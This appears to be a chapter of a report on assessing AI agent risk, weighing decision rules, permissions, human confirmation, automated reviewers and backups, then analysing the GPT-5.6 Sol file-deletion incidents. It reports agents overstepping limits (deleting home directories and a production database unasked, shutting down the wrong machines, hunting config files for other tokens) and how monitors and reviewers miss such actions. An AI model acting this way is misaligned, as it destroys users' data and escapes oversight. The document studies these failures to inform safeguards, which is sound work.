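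*Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics* (Sachs, 2011) defends the principle as a way to make firms research the risks of their products. This is a good reason to make developers pay for the evidence, but a rule that puts the burden of proof on them must also set how much proof is enough. Under the rule of three, no number of clean tests can show that an agent's failure rate is zero, so a company that demanded certainty would never deploy an agent.

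Grant and Quiggin's argument gives precaution a narrower role, in choices where one option is much better understood than the other. A company should then prefer the familiar option if

weight given to unlisted events × extra harm from the unfamiliar option in those events > advantage of the unfamiliar option in listed events

On the listed risks alone, the payroll agent with its automatic check is $30,000 a year better than the clerks. If the company gives unlisted events a weight of 2%, it should keep the clerks when the agent would do over $1.5 million more harm than they would in those events. This method lets the company reach a decision, but the company can only guess the weight and the extra harm.

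### The upper end of the range and the smallest worst regret

If the company trusts a range more than any single figure, it can plan for the upper end. Suppose it doubts the $40,000 estimate for the payroll agent and believes only that the yearly loss with the automatic check is between $8,000 and $120,000. As before, human review would prevent five-eighths of that loss. At the upper end that is $75,000, and the clerks are the cheapest choice.

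Planning for the worst case is simple, but it ignores how much the company gives up if the worst case doesn't happen. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025), a review of methods in climate economics, describes the resulting choices as often too conservative. Worst-case planning can also penalise an option just because nobody has studied it much, since that option will have the widest range. Even the upper end of the range depends on the analysis being sound. Ord and colleagues warn that the most extreme assumptions compatible with the data don't protect against a mistaken theory, model or calculation.

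Another rule, minimax regret, compares each option with the best one available in the same circumstances:

regret of an option = its cost − the cost of the cheapest option in those circumstances

The company then chooses the option with the smallest worst regret.

| | Total cost if the loss is low | Total cost if it is high | Regret if low | Regret if high | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
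| Agent with automatic check | $28,000 | $140,000 | $0 | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Agent with check and human review | $73,000 | $115,000 | $45,000 | $25,000 | $45,000 |
| Payroll clerks | $90,000 | $90,000 | $62,000 | $0 | $62,000 |

The automatic check alone is cheapest at the original estimate, and the clerks are cheapest at the upper end of the range. Adding the human review is not the cheapest choice at any loss in the range, but minimax regret favours it because its cost is never very far from the lowest.

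The rule needs no probabilities, but it does need the range and a complete list of options. Manski (2026) notes in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* that the rule offers no protection against possibilities that nobody has listed. The rule can also behave oddly, because removing an option that the company was never going to choose can change its decision. For example, if the clerks have all left and the company can only choose between the two versions of the agent, the worst regret for the automatic check falls to $25,000 and the company should skip the review.

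Manski shows that the rule favours splitting people between two options when that is possible. If the company's costs rise in proportion to the number of employees, it should have the agent, with its automatic check, pay about 55% of them and have the clerks pay the rest. The company's worst regret would then be only about $28,000.

### Bans on some outcomes

These rules all treat a harm that the company could pay for the same way as one it must never cause. Touzet and colleagues reviewed nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations, and found that all five combine estimates with fixed requirements that apply whatever the probability. For example, an aircraft must be able to climb safely after an engine fails at the worst moment of take-off, however rarely that happens.

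The US Navy's SUBSAFE programme certifies that a submarine's hull will stay watertight and that the boat can recover from flooding. It doesn't accept probabilities as evidence, because nobody can verify them. Engineers must instead provide facts that others can verify, such as measurements of hull strength. The programme is a counterexample to the idea that acting on an estimate is always better than acting without one.

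Touzet and colleagues want similar guarantees for the most severe AI risks and estimates for the rest. But they acknowledge that developers can't provide guarantees for current models. Nobody can list all the accidents a general-purpose model might cause, a model may find a way around a rule, and nobody can directly test for some catastrophes, such as loss of control. They therefore call for research on AI systems with provable safety properties.

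Putting the control outside the model can sometimes give a company a guarantee even if it doesn't understand the model. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) recommends pairing a car's machine-learning system with a simpler safety system that engineers can verify by conventional methods. For the server agent, this could be backup storage that blocks all deletions for 30 days. The company then needs to know that the storage works, but not how often the agent will try to delete something.

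This approach works only for outcomes that somebody has thought of and that a simple mechanism can block. A storage system can block a deletion, but no simple mechanism can recognise every misleading email. Bans can also conflict. If a customer has a legal right to have a record erased immediately, the company can't also block every deletion for 30 days.

### Starting small

A company that knows very little about an agent can give it limited access and widen that access as evidence comes in. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes a formal version of this approach for self-driving cars, called "confidence bootstrapping". The operator calculates a cautious lower bound on the chance of getting through the next period without a failure and limits the deployment accordingly. Each period of safe driving then raises the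 bound.

Suppose the company thinks there is an 80% chance that the server agent never deletes a live folder by mistake, and a 20% chance that it is faulty and does so about once in 1,000 tasks. If the company gives the agent all 20,000 of the year's tasks and checks the results in December, a faulty agent will have deleted about 20 folders. Starting with 100 tasks, widening access only after clean results and stopping at the first deletion would limit the loss to one folder. After 3,000 tasks without a deletion, the chance that the agent is faulty falls from 20% to about 1%.

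The chance of at least one deletion during the year is about 20% either way. Staged access limits the number of accidents, and it can make the first one less harmful if the agent starts with unimportant files, but it doesn't make the agent safer. It also requires someone to notice the first accident promptly and have the authority to stop the agent.

The early tasks must also resemble the later ones, which becomes less likely as the agent's access widens. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) calculates how much safe operation in one setting can support confidence in another. In its example, an autonomous vehicle has completed 200 scenarios without failure in the new setting. Adding 1,000 failure-free scenarios from the old setting raises confidence in its safety only from 84.4% to 89.9%. The initial assumptions limit the total gain, so more driving in the old setting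 can't make up for weak assumptions about the new one. An agent that can tell when it is being evaluated might also behave better while its access is limited.

Staged access protects least against a loss that happens once in 50 years, because the company will have given the agent full access long before the first such loss. For that kind of loss, the company needs a safeguard that works at every stage, such as backups that the agent can never delete.

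## Choosing among safeguards

A company that has estimated its risks and set its limits still has to decide which safeguards to pay for. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Risk Mitigations*, an online database, lists 2,206 proposed measures from 47 published frameworks, but it doesn't show which ones organisations use or how well they work. To compare safeguards, the company has to know which part of the risk each one changes, and by how much.

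### What each safeguard changes

The expected yearly loss from an agent depends on how likely each task is to cause harm, how much a harm costs on average and how many tasks the agent does. Most safeguards act mainly on one of these factors:

- Probability: the developer can train the model to stay within its task, and the company can narrow the agent's permissions or have a person confirm risky actions.
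- Severity: backups, spending limits and tools with an undo function make a harm less costly when it happens.
- Exposure: the company can give the agent fewer tasks or release it in stages.

*Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) describes a way to train models to finish a task with no more authority than it requires. Shavit and colleagues suggest giving agents cautious defaults, such as assuming that users would rather not spend money. Customers usually can't retrain a model, so they depend on the developer for safeguards like these.

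Some safeguards change two factors. Narrow permissions make a wrongful deletion less likely and also limit how much a single bad command can destroy.

Reducing exposure always works, but the company gives up some of the agent's benefits. It loses least by withdrawing the most dangerous tasks first. In the earlier example of a changing workload, handing the clean-ups back to engineers would prevent all the unwanted deletions and leave the agent with 90% of its work.

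The right kind of safeguard also depends on the harm. A backup can restore a deleted record but can't undo a leak. Nagaraj and Lee prove, within their model, that only prevention works against irreversible harm. They assume that no reviewer can intercept the harmful action. This assumption is realistic for an agent that can wipe a database in nine seconds, but too pessimistic for one that has to wait for approval.

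### The server agent's options

Suppose the company expects one wrongful deletion a year, as before, and has worked out what one would cost. With its existing nightly backups, it can recover from 95% of deletions, at $20,000 each. The other 5% are unrecoverable and cost $2 million each. The expected loss per year is

0.95 × $20,000 + 0.05 × $2,000,000 = $119,000

The company is considering three safeguards, and the figures for them are also invented. Having an engineer confirm every deletion would cost $60,000 a year in working time and stop 75% of the wrongful ones. Extra backups on separate storage would cost $15,000 and cut the unrecoverable share from 5% to 0.5%. Narrow permissions, which somebody has to design and maintain for each kind of task, would cost $40,000 and stop 90% of wrongful deletions.

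| Safeguards | Cost per year | Expected loss | Total | One unrecoverable loss every |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $119,000 | $119,000 | 20 years |
| Confirmation | $60,000 | $29,750 | $89,750 | 80 years |
| Backups | $15,000 | $29,900 | $44,900 | 200 years |
| Permissions | $40,000 | $11,900 | $51,900 | 200 years |
| Confirmation and backups | $75,000 | $7,475 | $82,475 | 800 years |
| Confirmation and permissions | $100,000 | $2,975 | $102,975 | 800 years |
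| Backups and permissions | $55,000 | $2,990 | $57,990 | 2,000 years |
| All three | $115,000 | $748 | $115,748 | 8,000 years |

Under the rule of least expected total cost, the company would buy only the backups. If it also had a fixed limit of one unrecoverable loss in 1,000 years, backups alone would allow such losses five times too often. Only the two combinations that include both backups and permissions meet the limit. The cheaper of the two costs $13,090 a year more than backups alone.

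The value of a safeguard depends on which others are already in place. Confirmation prevents $89,250 of expected loss if the company has no other safeguards, but only about $2,200 if it already has backups and narrow permissions. A company that assessed each safeguard separately would approve all three and spend $60,000 a year on confirmation for little added protection.

The estimate of one deletion a year may also be wrong. If the true figure is ten, backups and permissions together are the cheapest choice, at $84,900, while backups alone cost $314,000. But with that pair the company would expect an unrecoverable loss every 200 years, and with all three safeguards, one every 800. None of the listed options meets the limit, so the company has to reduce the agent's access. It would have to withdraw enough work to remove a fifth of the deletions if it uses all three safeguards, or four-fifths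 if it uses only backups and permissions. If clean-ups are 10% of the tasks and cause all the deletions, withdrawing four-fifths of them would leave the agent with 92% of its tasks.

A much smaller error can change which option is cheapest. Backups alone cost least up to about 1.4 deletions a year, permissions alone between 1.4 and 1.7, and both together above that. If a company estimates one deletion a year and the estimate is too low by a factor of 1.5, the median error in OpenAI's chatbot forecasts, backups alone are the wrong choice. A company that buys both safeguards spends $13,090 too much if the true figure is one, but a company that buys only backups loses $229,100 more than if it had bought both if the true figure is ten. A company that doubts its estimate should therefore probably buy both, even if it has no fixed limit.

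### Do narrow permissions stop 90%?

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* recommends "least privilege", which means giving an agent only the access its current task requires and adjusting that access as the task changes. However well an agent reasons, it can't misuse a credential it never receives. Companies have rarely tailored employees' access to each task because reissuing permissions that often takes too much time. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) points out that an agent's task arrives as text, so software can work out the permissions when someone assigns it.

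Some evidence suggests that a figure near 90% is achievable. *SkillScope* (2026) narrows the permissions of "skills", packages of instructions and code that people add to agents. In a test on 95 skills with excessive privileges, it suppressed about 89% of the excessive actions, and agents could still complete all 249 legitimate tasks, compared with only 144 under another method. Preserving legitimate tasks matters because engineers are likely to turn off a safeguard that stops the agent from doing its job. The 89% is only a rough guide, though, because an excessive action by a skill differs from a wrongful deletion on a server.

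Something outside the model also has to enforce the permissions. Dhuri (2026), in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, tested a one-page file of written rules for coding agents, along with a filter that blocked forbidden requests to a mock service. Agents behind the filter attempted 11 forbidden requests, all of which it blocked. The attempts came in five of the agents' 90 steps, and the rules file was in place for two of those steps. In 45 separate runs with no filter and a neutral file instead of the rules, forbidden requests reached the service seven times. These numbers are small, and an error in the test script kept Dhuri from measuring whether the rules changed what agents did without a filter.

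The written rules also made OpenAI's Codex worse at its tasks. It passed 99.0% of the hidden tests of its work without the rules file and 67.7% with it, mainly because it followed a general rule that conflicted with the tasks. The other three agents' pass rates changed by less than 2.5 percentage points.

Instructions can still help when they are specific. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents harmless tasks and counted how often they did something outside the task, such as deleting a backup of passwords during a cleanup. In one set of 76 scenarios, an agent never acted outside the task when the request said what it was allowed to touch, but did so 17.1% of the time when the request didn't. In a larger and more varied set, the difference was only 2.6 percentage points.

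Instructions seem to work worst after something has gone wrong. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026) cites earlier research in which agents chose unnecessarily powerful tools more often after failures, and telling them to use the least privilege then helped only a little. Labelling each tool with its privilege level reduced the problem in every model that had it at a measurable rate. The labels worked better when combined with the instruction, but the paper recommends using them in addition to outside enforcement, not in place of it.

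Even deciding which permissions are narrowest can be difficult. The server agent could move a folder with permission to rename anything on one disk, or with permission to copy and delete within one folder and write to another. Neither set contains the other, so somebody has to judge which is safer. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) found that between 29.8% and 33.3% of tasks on Microsoft Graph, an interface to Microsoft's business services, have more than one narrowest set of permissions. The share was 3.2% for Google's services.

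Permissions also cannot prevent mistakes inside the area they allow. Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described agents that stayed within their permitted workspace but did more than anyone had asked. A server agent that is allowed to delete old folders can still delete the wrong old folder. The mistaken deletions that the company's permissions allow are likely to look much like legitimate work, so a reviewer will find them harder to catch.

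### Does confirmation stop 75%?

The assumption about confirmation looks much too optimistic. Anthropic tested it with Claude Code, its coding agent, and reported the results in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026). It hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused the command.

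If the company's engineers did no better, the expected loss with confirmation would be about $102,800. Adding the $60,000 cost of the engineers' time would bring the total to about $162,800, far more than the expected loss with no safeguard. Used alone, confirmation has to stop just over half of wrongful deletions to pay for itself.

The testers had nothing of their own at stake in the test environment, so they may have been less careful than engineers looking after their own servers. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it was promoting an automated alternative. But approval fatigue, the tendency to stop reading requests after seeing too many, was still clear within the experiment. The testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's requests, but most of those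 are probably harmless, so this figure alone doesn't show that people have stopped reading.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports better results from 113 people with no professional software background. Each supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. People who approved every action separately blocked roughly 60% of the seven. That is far above 13.6%, but they checked only 18 actions, more than a third of which were wrong. The server agent's reviewer might see thousands of correct deletions for every wrongful one, which is closer to the conditions in Anthropic's test.

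Reviewers also miss problems when they are looking for them. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people ran tests and inspected an agent's output but never produced the evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. They were about equally confident on every task, although they found the defects much more often on some tasks than on others. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested a new display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it and felt more confident, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve.

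Approval requests are often part of the problem. Zhong and colleagues found that weaknesses in user review contributed to the misuse in 105 of their 290 reports of agents misusing files. In 80 of these, the agent's actions were approved automatically, and in 31 the request told the user too little. For example, an engineer who approves "python3 setup.py" is approving whatever that script contains.

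Some users turn safeguards off. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission prompts disabled, and Codex users can also remove its approvals and sandbox. A company estimating how much a safeguard helps should count only the time that the safeguard is on.

### Asking less often

Standing rules can reduce the number of approval requests, but they may also let more overreach through. Yan had one group choose "allow", "ask" or "never" in advance for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. This cut the average number of requests from 18.0 to 10.9, but the group blocked 20 percentage points less overreach than people who approved each action. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed most of the decisions. When asked, people had approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead.

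Asking people about plans may work better than asking about individual commands. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it shows them, compared with 3% of individual requests. That suggests they read the plans, although they may reject many because they are poor solutions, not because they are dangerous. *Let the Agent Do It?* recommends that requests show whether the user could undo the action. The server company could ask for confirmation only when no backup exists, so that requests would be rare enough to get an engineer's attention. It could also measure its engineers' performance as Anthropic did, by occasionally inserting a fake request to delete something important.

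How readily an agent stops to ask also matters. Qu and colleagues found out-of-scope actions in 0.2% to 4.5% of runs with OpenHands, an agent framework that asks before continuing, and in 5.4% to 27.7% with three more permissive products. With the same model, Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6, the rate ranged from 1.1% in OpenHands to 27.7% in Claude Code. OpenHands also completed slightly more of the tasks, so its lower rate doesn't seem to come from doing less work. But the products also differ in other ways, and the comparison doesn't show how well people would have answered the agent's questions.

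Another option is to have a second model review each action. Anthropic's automated reviewer blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the experiment with paid testers. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that an earlier version of the reviewer missed 17% of 52 real dangerous actions that agents had attempted in Anthropic employees' sessions. With so few cases, the true miss rate could easily be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The reviewer blocked only 0.4% of ordinary actions, so it would seldom interrupt an engineer's work.

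In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly treated the user's request as consent. For example, it treated a request to "clean up" some proposed code changes as permission to overwrite their history. This weakness is worrying for the server agent, which is often given instructions like "clean up this disk". Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes an outside test in which the system missed 81% of risky actions across 128 deliberately ambiguous scenarios. Many never reached the reviewer, because edits to files inside a project skip it. Anthropic still recommends that a person review important changes to live systems.

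### Safeguards that fail together

The table of options multiplies the safeguards' effects. Permissions let through 10% of wrongful deletions, and 0.5% of those are unrecoverable, which gives one unrecoverable loss every 2,000 years. This estimate is correct only if the deletions that get past the permissions are no harder to recover from than the others.

If the server agent or the clean-up agent described earlier can reach the extra backups, then in the worst case the backups never help after a wrongful deletion, and the unrecoverable share returns to 5%. With both backups and permissions in place, the company would then expect an unrecoverable loss every 200 years, which is more often than the limit allows. The two safeguards would also cost $66,900 in total, $15,000 more than permissions alone, because the extra backups do nothing against this accident. The pair would still meet the limit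 if the extra backup was lost in no more than about one in nine deletions.

A rarer shared cause can do even more damage. An administrator's credential might override both the permissions and the protection on the backups. If the agent finds and uses one in just 1% of its attempted wrongful deletions, the yearly chance of an unrecoverable loss is

0.01 + 0.99 × 0.0005 ≈ 0.0105

or about one in 95 years. The shared cause now accounts for about 95% of the risk, so improving the permissions or the backups further would hardly help. The company should make sure that no credential on the server can reach both.

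Agents look for such credentials. Dhuri left an access token with broad permissions in the files the agents were working on. OpenCode, running a DeepSeek model, used the token in all five of its runs that lacked the rules file. Anthropic's incident log includes an agent that hit an authentication error and began searching configuration files for other tokens.

Reviewers can share weaknesses too. Anthropic's experiment tested people and software on the same 1,053 dangerous commands, which allows a rough check. The software missed 116. If people's mistakes had been independent of the software's, people would have stopped about 16 of those, but they stopped only six. Presumably some commands look harmless to both. A company that adds a human reviewer to an automated one should therefore expect less benefit than multiplying their miss rates would suggest.

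Shavit and colleagues warned that whatever causes an agent to malfunction may also cause a model monitoring it to malfunction. Anthropic tries to avoid this by hiding the agent's explanations and tool results from the reviewer, which receives only the user's messages and the agent's commands. This prevents the agent from persuading the reviewer to approve an action. The reviewer also performed better on overeager actions without the hidden material. But it can't use the tool results to check facts, such as whether the agent identified the folder the user meant.

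### Estimating the risk of each action

An estimate made before deployment is an average over many tasks. Some safeguards make a new estimate before each action, so they can account for which folder the agent is about to delete and what the user just asked for.

Satta Chiris and Mishra (2025), in *AURA*, propose a score from 0 to 100. A language model rates an action from 0 to 1 on several dimensions, such as privacy, consent and reversibility, and the score is their weighted average:

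score = 100 × (u₁r₁ + u₂r₂ + … + uₖrₖ) / (u₁ + u₂ + … + uₖ)

where rᵢ is the rating on dimension *i* and uᵢ is that dimension's weight. Each rating can itself be an average over several contexts. With the suggested thresholds, the agent goes ahead if the score is below 30, applies extra safeguards between 30 and 60, and refers the action to a person above that. In Satta Chiris and Mishra's example, an agent about to sign up for an account on an untrusted website scores 58, so it first confirms the email address and verifies the user's identity.

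Averaging the ratings can hide a serious danger. Suppose the server agent is about to delete the only copy of a folder. The model rates irreversibility at 1.0, and privacy, consent, fairness and transparency at 0.1 each. With equal weights, the score is 28, so the agent goes ahead. AURA also measures how unevenly the ratings are spread, on a second scale from 0 to 100. This action scores 72 on that scale, and AURA recommends reviewing the outlier. The company would therefore have to use both measures, or require a review whenever the irreversibility rating is high.

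The score isn't a probability, so the company can't multiply it by a loss or compare it with a limit of one loss in 1,000 years. Satta Chiris and Mishra illustrate it with a single case and don't compare scores with actual harms. AURA also stores past decisions, and if a user consistently approves an action, it can later let similar low-risk actions go ahead automatically. This saves time, but AURA will treat approvals as preferences even if the user gave them out of habit.

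Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, aim for an upper bound on the probability of harm. They start from a set of theories about how the world works, one of which is true, and update the probability of each theory as evidence comes in. Before an action, the system finds the highest probability of harm predicted by any theory that is still plausible. It uses that probability as the upper bound and blocks the action if the bound is too high.

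For the server agent, the theories might be about an old folder that it wants to delete:

| Theory | Current probability | Chance of harm if the agent deletes the folder |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody needs the folder | 90% | 0.1% |
| A yearly accounting job reads it | 9% | 60% |
| The law requires the company to keep it | 1% | 100% |

A rule that blocks actions with more than a 10% chance of harm would allow the deletion if it used the average, which is about 6.5%. Bengio and colleagues instead count a theory as plausible if it has at least a share α of the combined probability of itself and every more probable theory. With α at 5%, the accounting theory qualifies and the legal one doesn't, so the bound is 60% and the system blocks the deletion. Lowering α to 0.5% also admits the legal theory and raises the bound to 100%.

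The method comes with a guarantee. The chance that the bound holds at every step is at least

1 − α / (initial probability of the true theory)

If the three theories started out equally probable, the guarantee is 85% for an α of 5% and 98.5% for an α of 0.5%. Greater confidence requires considering less probable theories, which blocks more actions. This tradeoff gets much worse with more theories. With 1,000 equally probable theories, a 95% guarantee would need an α of one in 20,000, and very unlikely theories could then block harmless actions.

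Bengio and colleagues saw this problem in a simple computer game. An agent chose repeatedly among ten options to earn rewards, but too large a reward caused an explosion that ended the game. With a very low α, explosions were rare, but the system rejected almost every choice and the agent earned little. With a high α, it rejected few choices and explosions were frequent. With values in between, the system did about as well as one that used the average, sometimes slightly better and sometimes slightly worse, so the experiment did not show a practical advantage over the simpler method.

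Nobody yet knows how to do these calculations for an agent on real servers. Bengio and colleagues list several unsolved problems, including how to turn a plain-language description of harm into something a computer can assign a probability to, and how to stop an agent from finding loopholes in the estimator. The guarantee also holds only if the true theory is among those the system considers. For example, if every theory leaves out the clean-up agent, the system can't predict that the clean-up agent will delete the backup.

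Limits on single actions also have to be extremely strict, because small risks add up. The server agent takes a million steps a year, so a limit of one unrecoverable loss in 1,000 years allows an average risk of one in a billion per step. By the rule of three, confirming a rate that low would take three billion steps without such a loss. A rough estimate for each action can still help pick out the few deletions that an engineer should see, and an engineer who gets fewer requests is more likely to read them.

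## A forecast compared with what happened: GPT-5.6 Sol

In July 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol after forecasting that it would overstep users' instructions more often than the previous model. Within days, users reported that Sol had deleted their files. Because OpenAI wrote down its forecast before the harm, we can ask which part of the assessment failed.

### The forecast

OpenAI previewed Sol on 26 June. At the US government's request, OpenAI at first gave access only to a small group of trusted partners, so few outsiders could have run into its faults before the general release on 9 July.

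The forecast is in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), which accompanied the release. OpenAI replayed its employees' past coding sessions up to a certain point and had both GPT-5.5 and Sol continue them, a method called deployment simulation. An automated monitor read each model's written reasoning and graded any misbehaviour on the 0-to-4 scale described earlier.

Most misbehaviour, such as a model overstating its confidence, got a low grade. Level 3 is for behaviour that a reasonable user would strongly object to. OpenAI's examples are deleting data from cloud storage without asking, disabling monitoring systems, disguising actions to get around security controls, and uploading sensitive data to unapproved services. OpenAI had not seen Sol do anything at level 4.

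OpenAI predicted that Sol would take level 3 actions more often than GPT-5.5, though still rarely. When it monitored employees already using Sol, it found increases of similar size. OpenAI attributed the increases to the model's eagerness to finish the task and its tendency to treat anything not clearly forbidden as allowed. Standing instructions to be persistent could make this worse.

In ChatGPT, by contrast, OpenAI expected Sol to make about 30% fewer false claims about finished work. A customer who read only the chat forecast would have misjudged the coding agent.

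One case from internal use closely resembles what the company with the server agent fears. A user authorised Sol to delete three remote virtual machines, numbered 1, 2 and 3 in OpenAI's summary. Sol couldn't find them where it looked, so without asking it chose machines 5, 6 and 7 instead, shut down the programs running on them and forcibly removed working copies of code. It stopped when the user objected, and acknowledged that some unsaved work might be lost.

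OpenAI also tested whether its models could finish a coding task without overwriting the user's changes. Sol scored 0.83, compared with 0.88 for GPT-5.5, so failures rose from roughly 12% to 17%. The testers had deliberately put those changes in the agent's way, so failures should be much rarer in ordinary use. Both models scored 0.44 on completing the task correctly without overwriting anything.

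Earlier models had received extra instructions to be careful about overwriting, both in this test and in the product. OpenAI dropped these instructions for GPT-5.6 and relied on training, because it wanted the model to work more independently. The lower score may be partly due to their absence.

OpenAI advised users to supervise the agent's work, particularly in long sessions. It also cautioned that a simulation based on its own employees' work mainly provided evidence about risk inside the company and did not directly measure safety elsewhere.

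### The lost files

The reports began on 10 July. Matt Shumer, who runs the AI company OthersideAI, said he lost "almost ALL" of the files on his Mac. According to eWeek's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data*, his screenshot showed the agent running "rm -rf", a command that deletes files immediately instead of moving them to the Trash. The agent later told Shumer that it had noticed the mistake and stopped the deletion, but many files were already gone.

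Bruno Lemos, a developer, lost a production database. *危！GPT-5.6会自动删文件，AI初创老板痛失整台Mac* (鹭羽, 2026) reports that he had asked Sol only for a little test data to try out an app locally. Sol produced the data, ran some tests and then began clearing data without being asked. Lemos had made a backup by hand an hour earlier. Another developer, Joey Kudish, lost files after Sol gave the wrong path to a subagent, a second agent it was using for part of the task. He also had backups.

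Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's work on Codex, said the company had investigated "a handful of reports" (quoted on 16 July by the programmer Willison, 2026). OpenAI found that the deletions most commonly happened when users had turned on full access mode and were running Codex without a sandbox, which limits the files an agent can change, and without auto-review, in which a second model checks risky commands.

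In these cases, the agent needed a temporary folder and tried to create one by changing $HOME, a setting that tells programs where the user's home directory is. It then deleted the real home directory by mistake. This could happen if, for example, the agent changed $HOME in one command and ran the clean-up in another, where $HOME still had its original value. The clean-up would then delete nearly all the user's files.

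That explanation doesn't fit Lemos's database or Kudish's wrong path, but Sottiaux had described it only as the most common cause. He also said such deletions were extremely rare and should not happen even in full access mode, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access*. OpenAI promised to steer users towards safer modes and add further protections.

By 20 August, Codex was checking the target of every deletion command before running it, according to Renascence's *OpenAI Fixes Codex Bug That Deleted User Files Without Consent* (2026). OpenAI had also blocked one way that full access mode could turn on unintentionally, which suggests some users may not have chosen it. Daily News' *OpenAI Mitigates Codex File Deletion Issue Caused by GPT-5.6 Models* adds that OpenAI told Codex not to reuse system settings such as $HOME for temporary files, and gave its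 models more safety training.

### Which part of the assessment failed?

The list of possible harms was good enough, since OpenAI had named unapproved deletion as an example of level 3 behaviour, described the case of the virtual machines and tested for overwriting. Similar accidents had already happened. Willison (2025) quoted a session in which Anthropic's Claude Code had wiped most of a user's Mac by including the home directory in a list of folders to delete. In *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a user of GPT-5.4 described asking Codex to remove unnecessary files from one project and losing about 700 gigabytes from the whole drive.

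The list of causes was less complete. The system card doesn't mention the mistake with $HOME. A stranger accident followed on 4 August, when a Windows user asked Codex to review the logs of earlier sessions and it deleted the user's home directory. *Data as Code* (Vaughan, 2026) traced the command to Codex's own safety instructions. A log contained a copy of them, and the program that runs commands treated part of that text as a command. An assessor couldn't reasonably be expected to predict this, but one who knew only that agents sometimes delete the wrong files could still have recommended a sandbox, which limits the damage whatever the cause.

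The estimate is harder to judge. It matched the direction and rough size of the change inside OpenAI. But nobody has published how many tasks outside users gave Sol or GPT-5.5, or how many of those tasks ended in lost files, so there is no outside rate to compare with the forecast. OpenAI also couldn't fairly check its ChatGPT forecasts for GPT-5.5 against real use, because it had changed its simulation so much since making them.

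The estimate may also have missed many accidents of the most common kind. The monitor looked for signs of misalignment in the model's reasoning. OpenAI counted carelessness, but an agent that means to delete a temporary folder and deletes the home directory instead may show nothing suspicious in its reasoning. What happened to Lemos's database fits the forecast of an overeager agent much better than the $HOME deletions do. The scale also puts a deleted cloud file and an emptied computer on the same level, so a forecast of more level 3 actions gave little idea of how much a user could lose.

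A more serious gap seems to have been that OpenAI described the rate as low but didn't estimate how many users would lose files. As an invented example, suppose outside users give Sol ten million coding tasks a week and one task in a million wipes a home directory. About ten people would then lose their files each week, but a simulation of 50,000 tasks would have only about a 5% chance of containing such a case. If it contained none, the upper limit from the rule of three would still be 600 wiped home directories a week.

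The number of people exposed also rose suddenly. Sol went from a small group of partners to the general public, and OpenAI merged Codex into its desktop app the same day, as Platformer's *OpenAI's big launch* reported. Some of the new users were probably less experienced than OpenAI's engineers and less likely to have backups.

The choice of safeguards looks like the biggest failure. OpenAI expected more overreach, yet it removed the cautionary instructions and relied partly on users to supervise. Supervision is weak protection against a command that can delete thousands of files before anyone reads it, and in full access mode without auto-review, the agent may never ask users for approval. Checking the target of each deletion would have been useful at almost any plausible failure rate, so OpenAI could have justified adding that check before the release without a better estimate.

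The rules for accepting risk lead to the same conclusion. If a wiped home directory costs its owner $10,000 and happens once in a million tasks, the expected loss is one cent per task. Many users would accept that for a capable agent. But at ten million tasks a week, the expected harm is $100,000 a week, borne by about ten people. An automatic check would probably cost far less. The risk could therefore be acceptable on average and still not be as low as reasonably practicable.

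Critics disagree about who was most at fault. 鹭羽 blames OpenAI for releasing Sol when it already knew about the problem. Vaughan (2026), in *The Agentic Blast Radius*, puts more weight on how people ran Sol, arguing that the sandbox "was never optional" and that none of the deletions reported by then had happened behind Codex's sandbox or approval requests. A possible exception came in September, when someone in the forum thread reported that a Mac had lost its documents with the sandbox on. The session log showed no command that would have deleted them, so the agent may not have been responsible.

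Vaughan's observation is good evidence that the sandbox works, but it doesn't settle who is to blame. One user who lost about 240 gigabytes said in the same thread that they had turned on full access because Codex struggled to create files inside the sandbox. OpenAI could have expected this, so its assessment needed to cover the agent running without a sandbox. OpenAI's view that the deletions shouldn't have happened even in full access mode also makes it hard to put all the blame on users.

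In OpenAI's defence, it disclosed the tendency, gave a real example and told people to supervise the agent. An agent that keeps going when it meets an obstacle is more useful, and OpenAI reports that Sol greatly sped up its own development work. The known deletions may have been a tiny share of all tasks. These are reasonable arguments for releasing Sol, but weaker ones for releasing it without a check on deletions.

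### The next model

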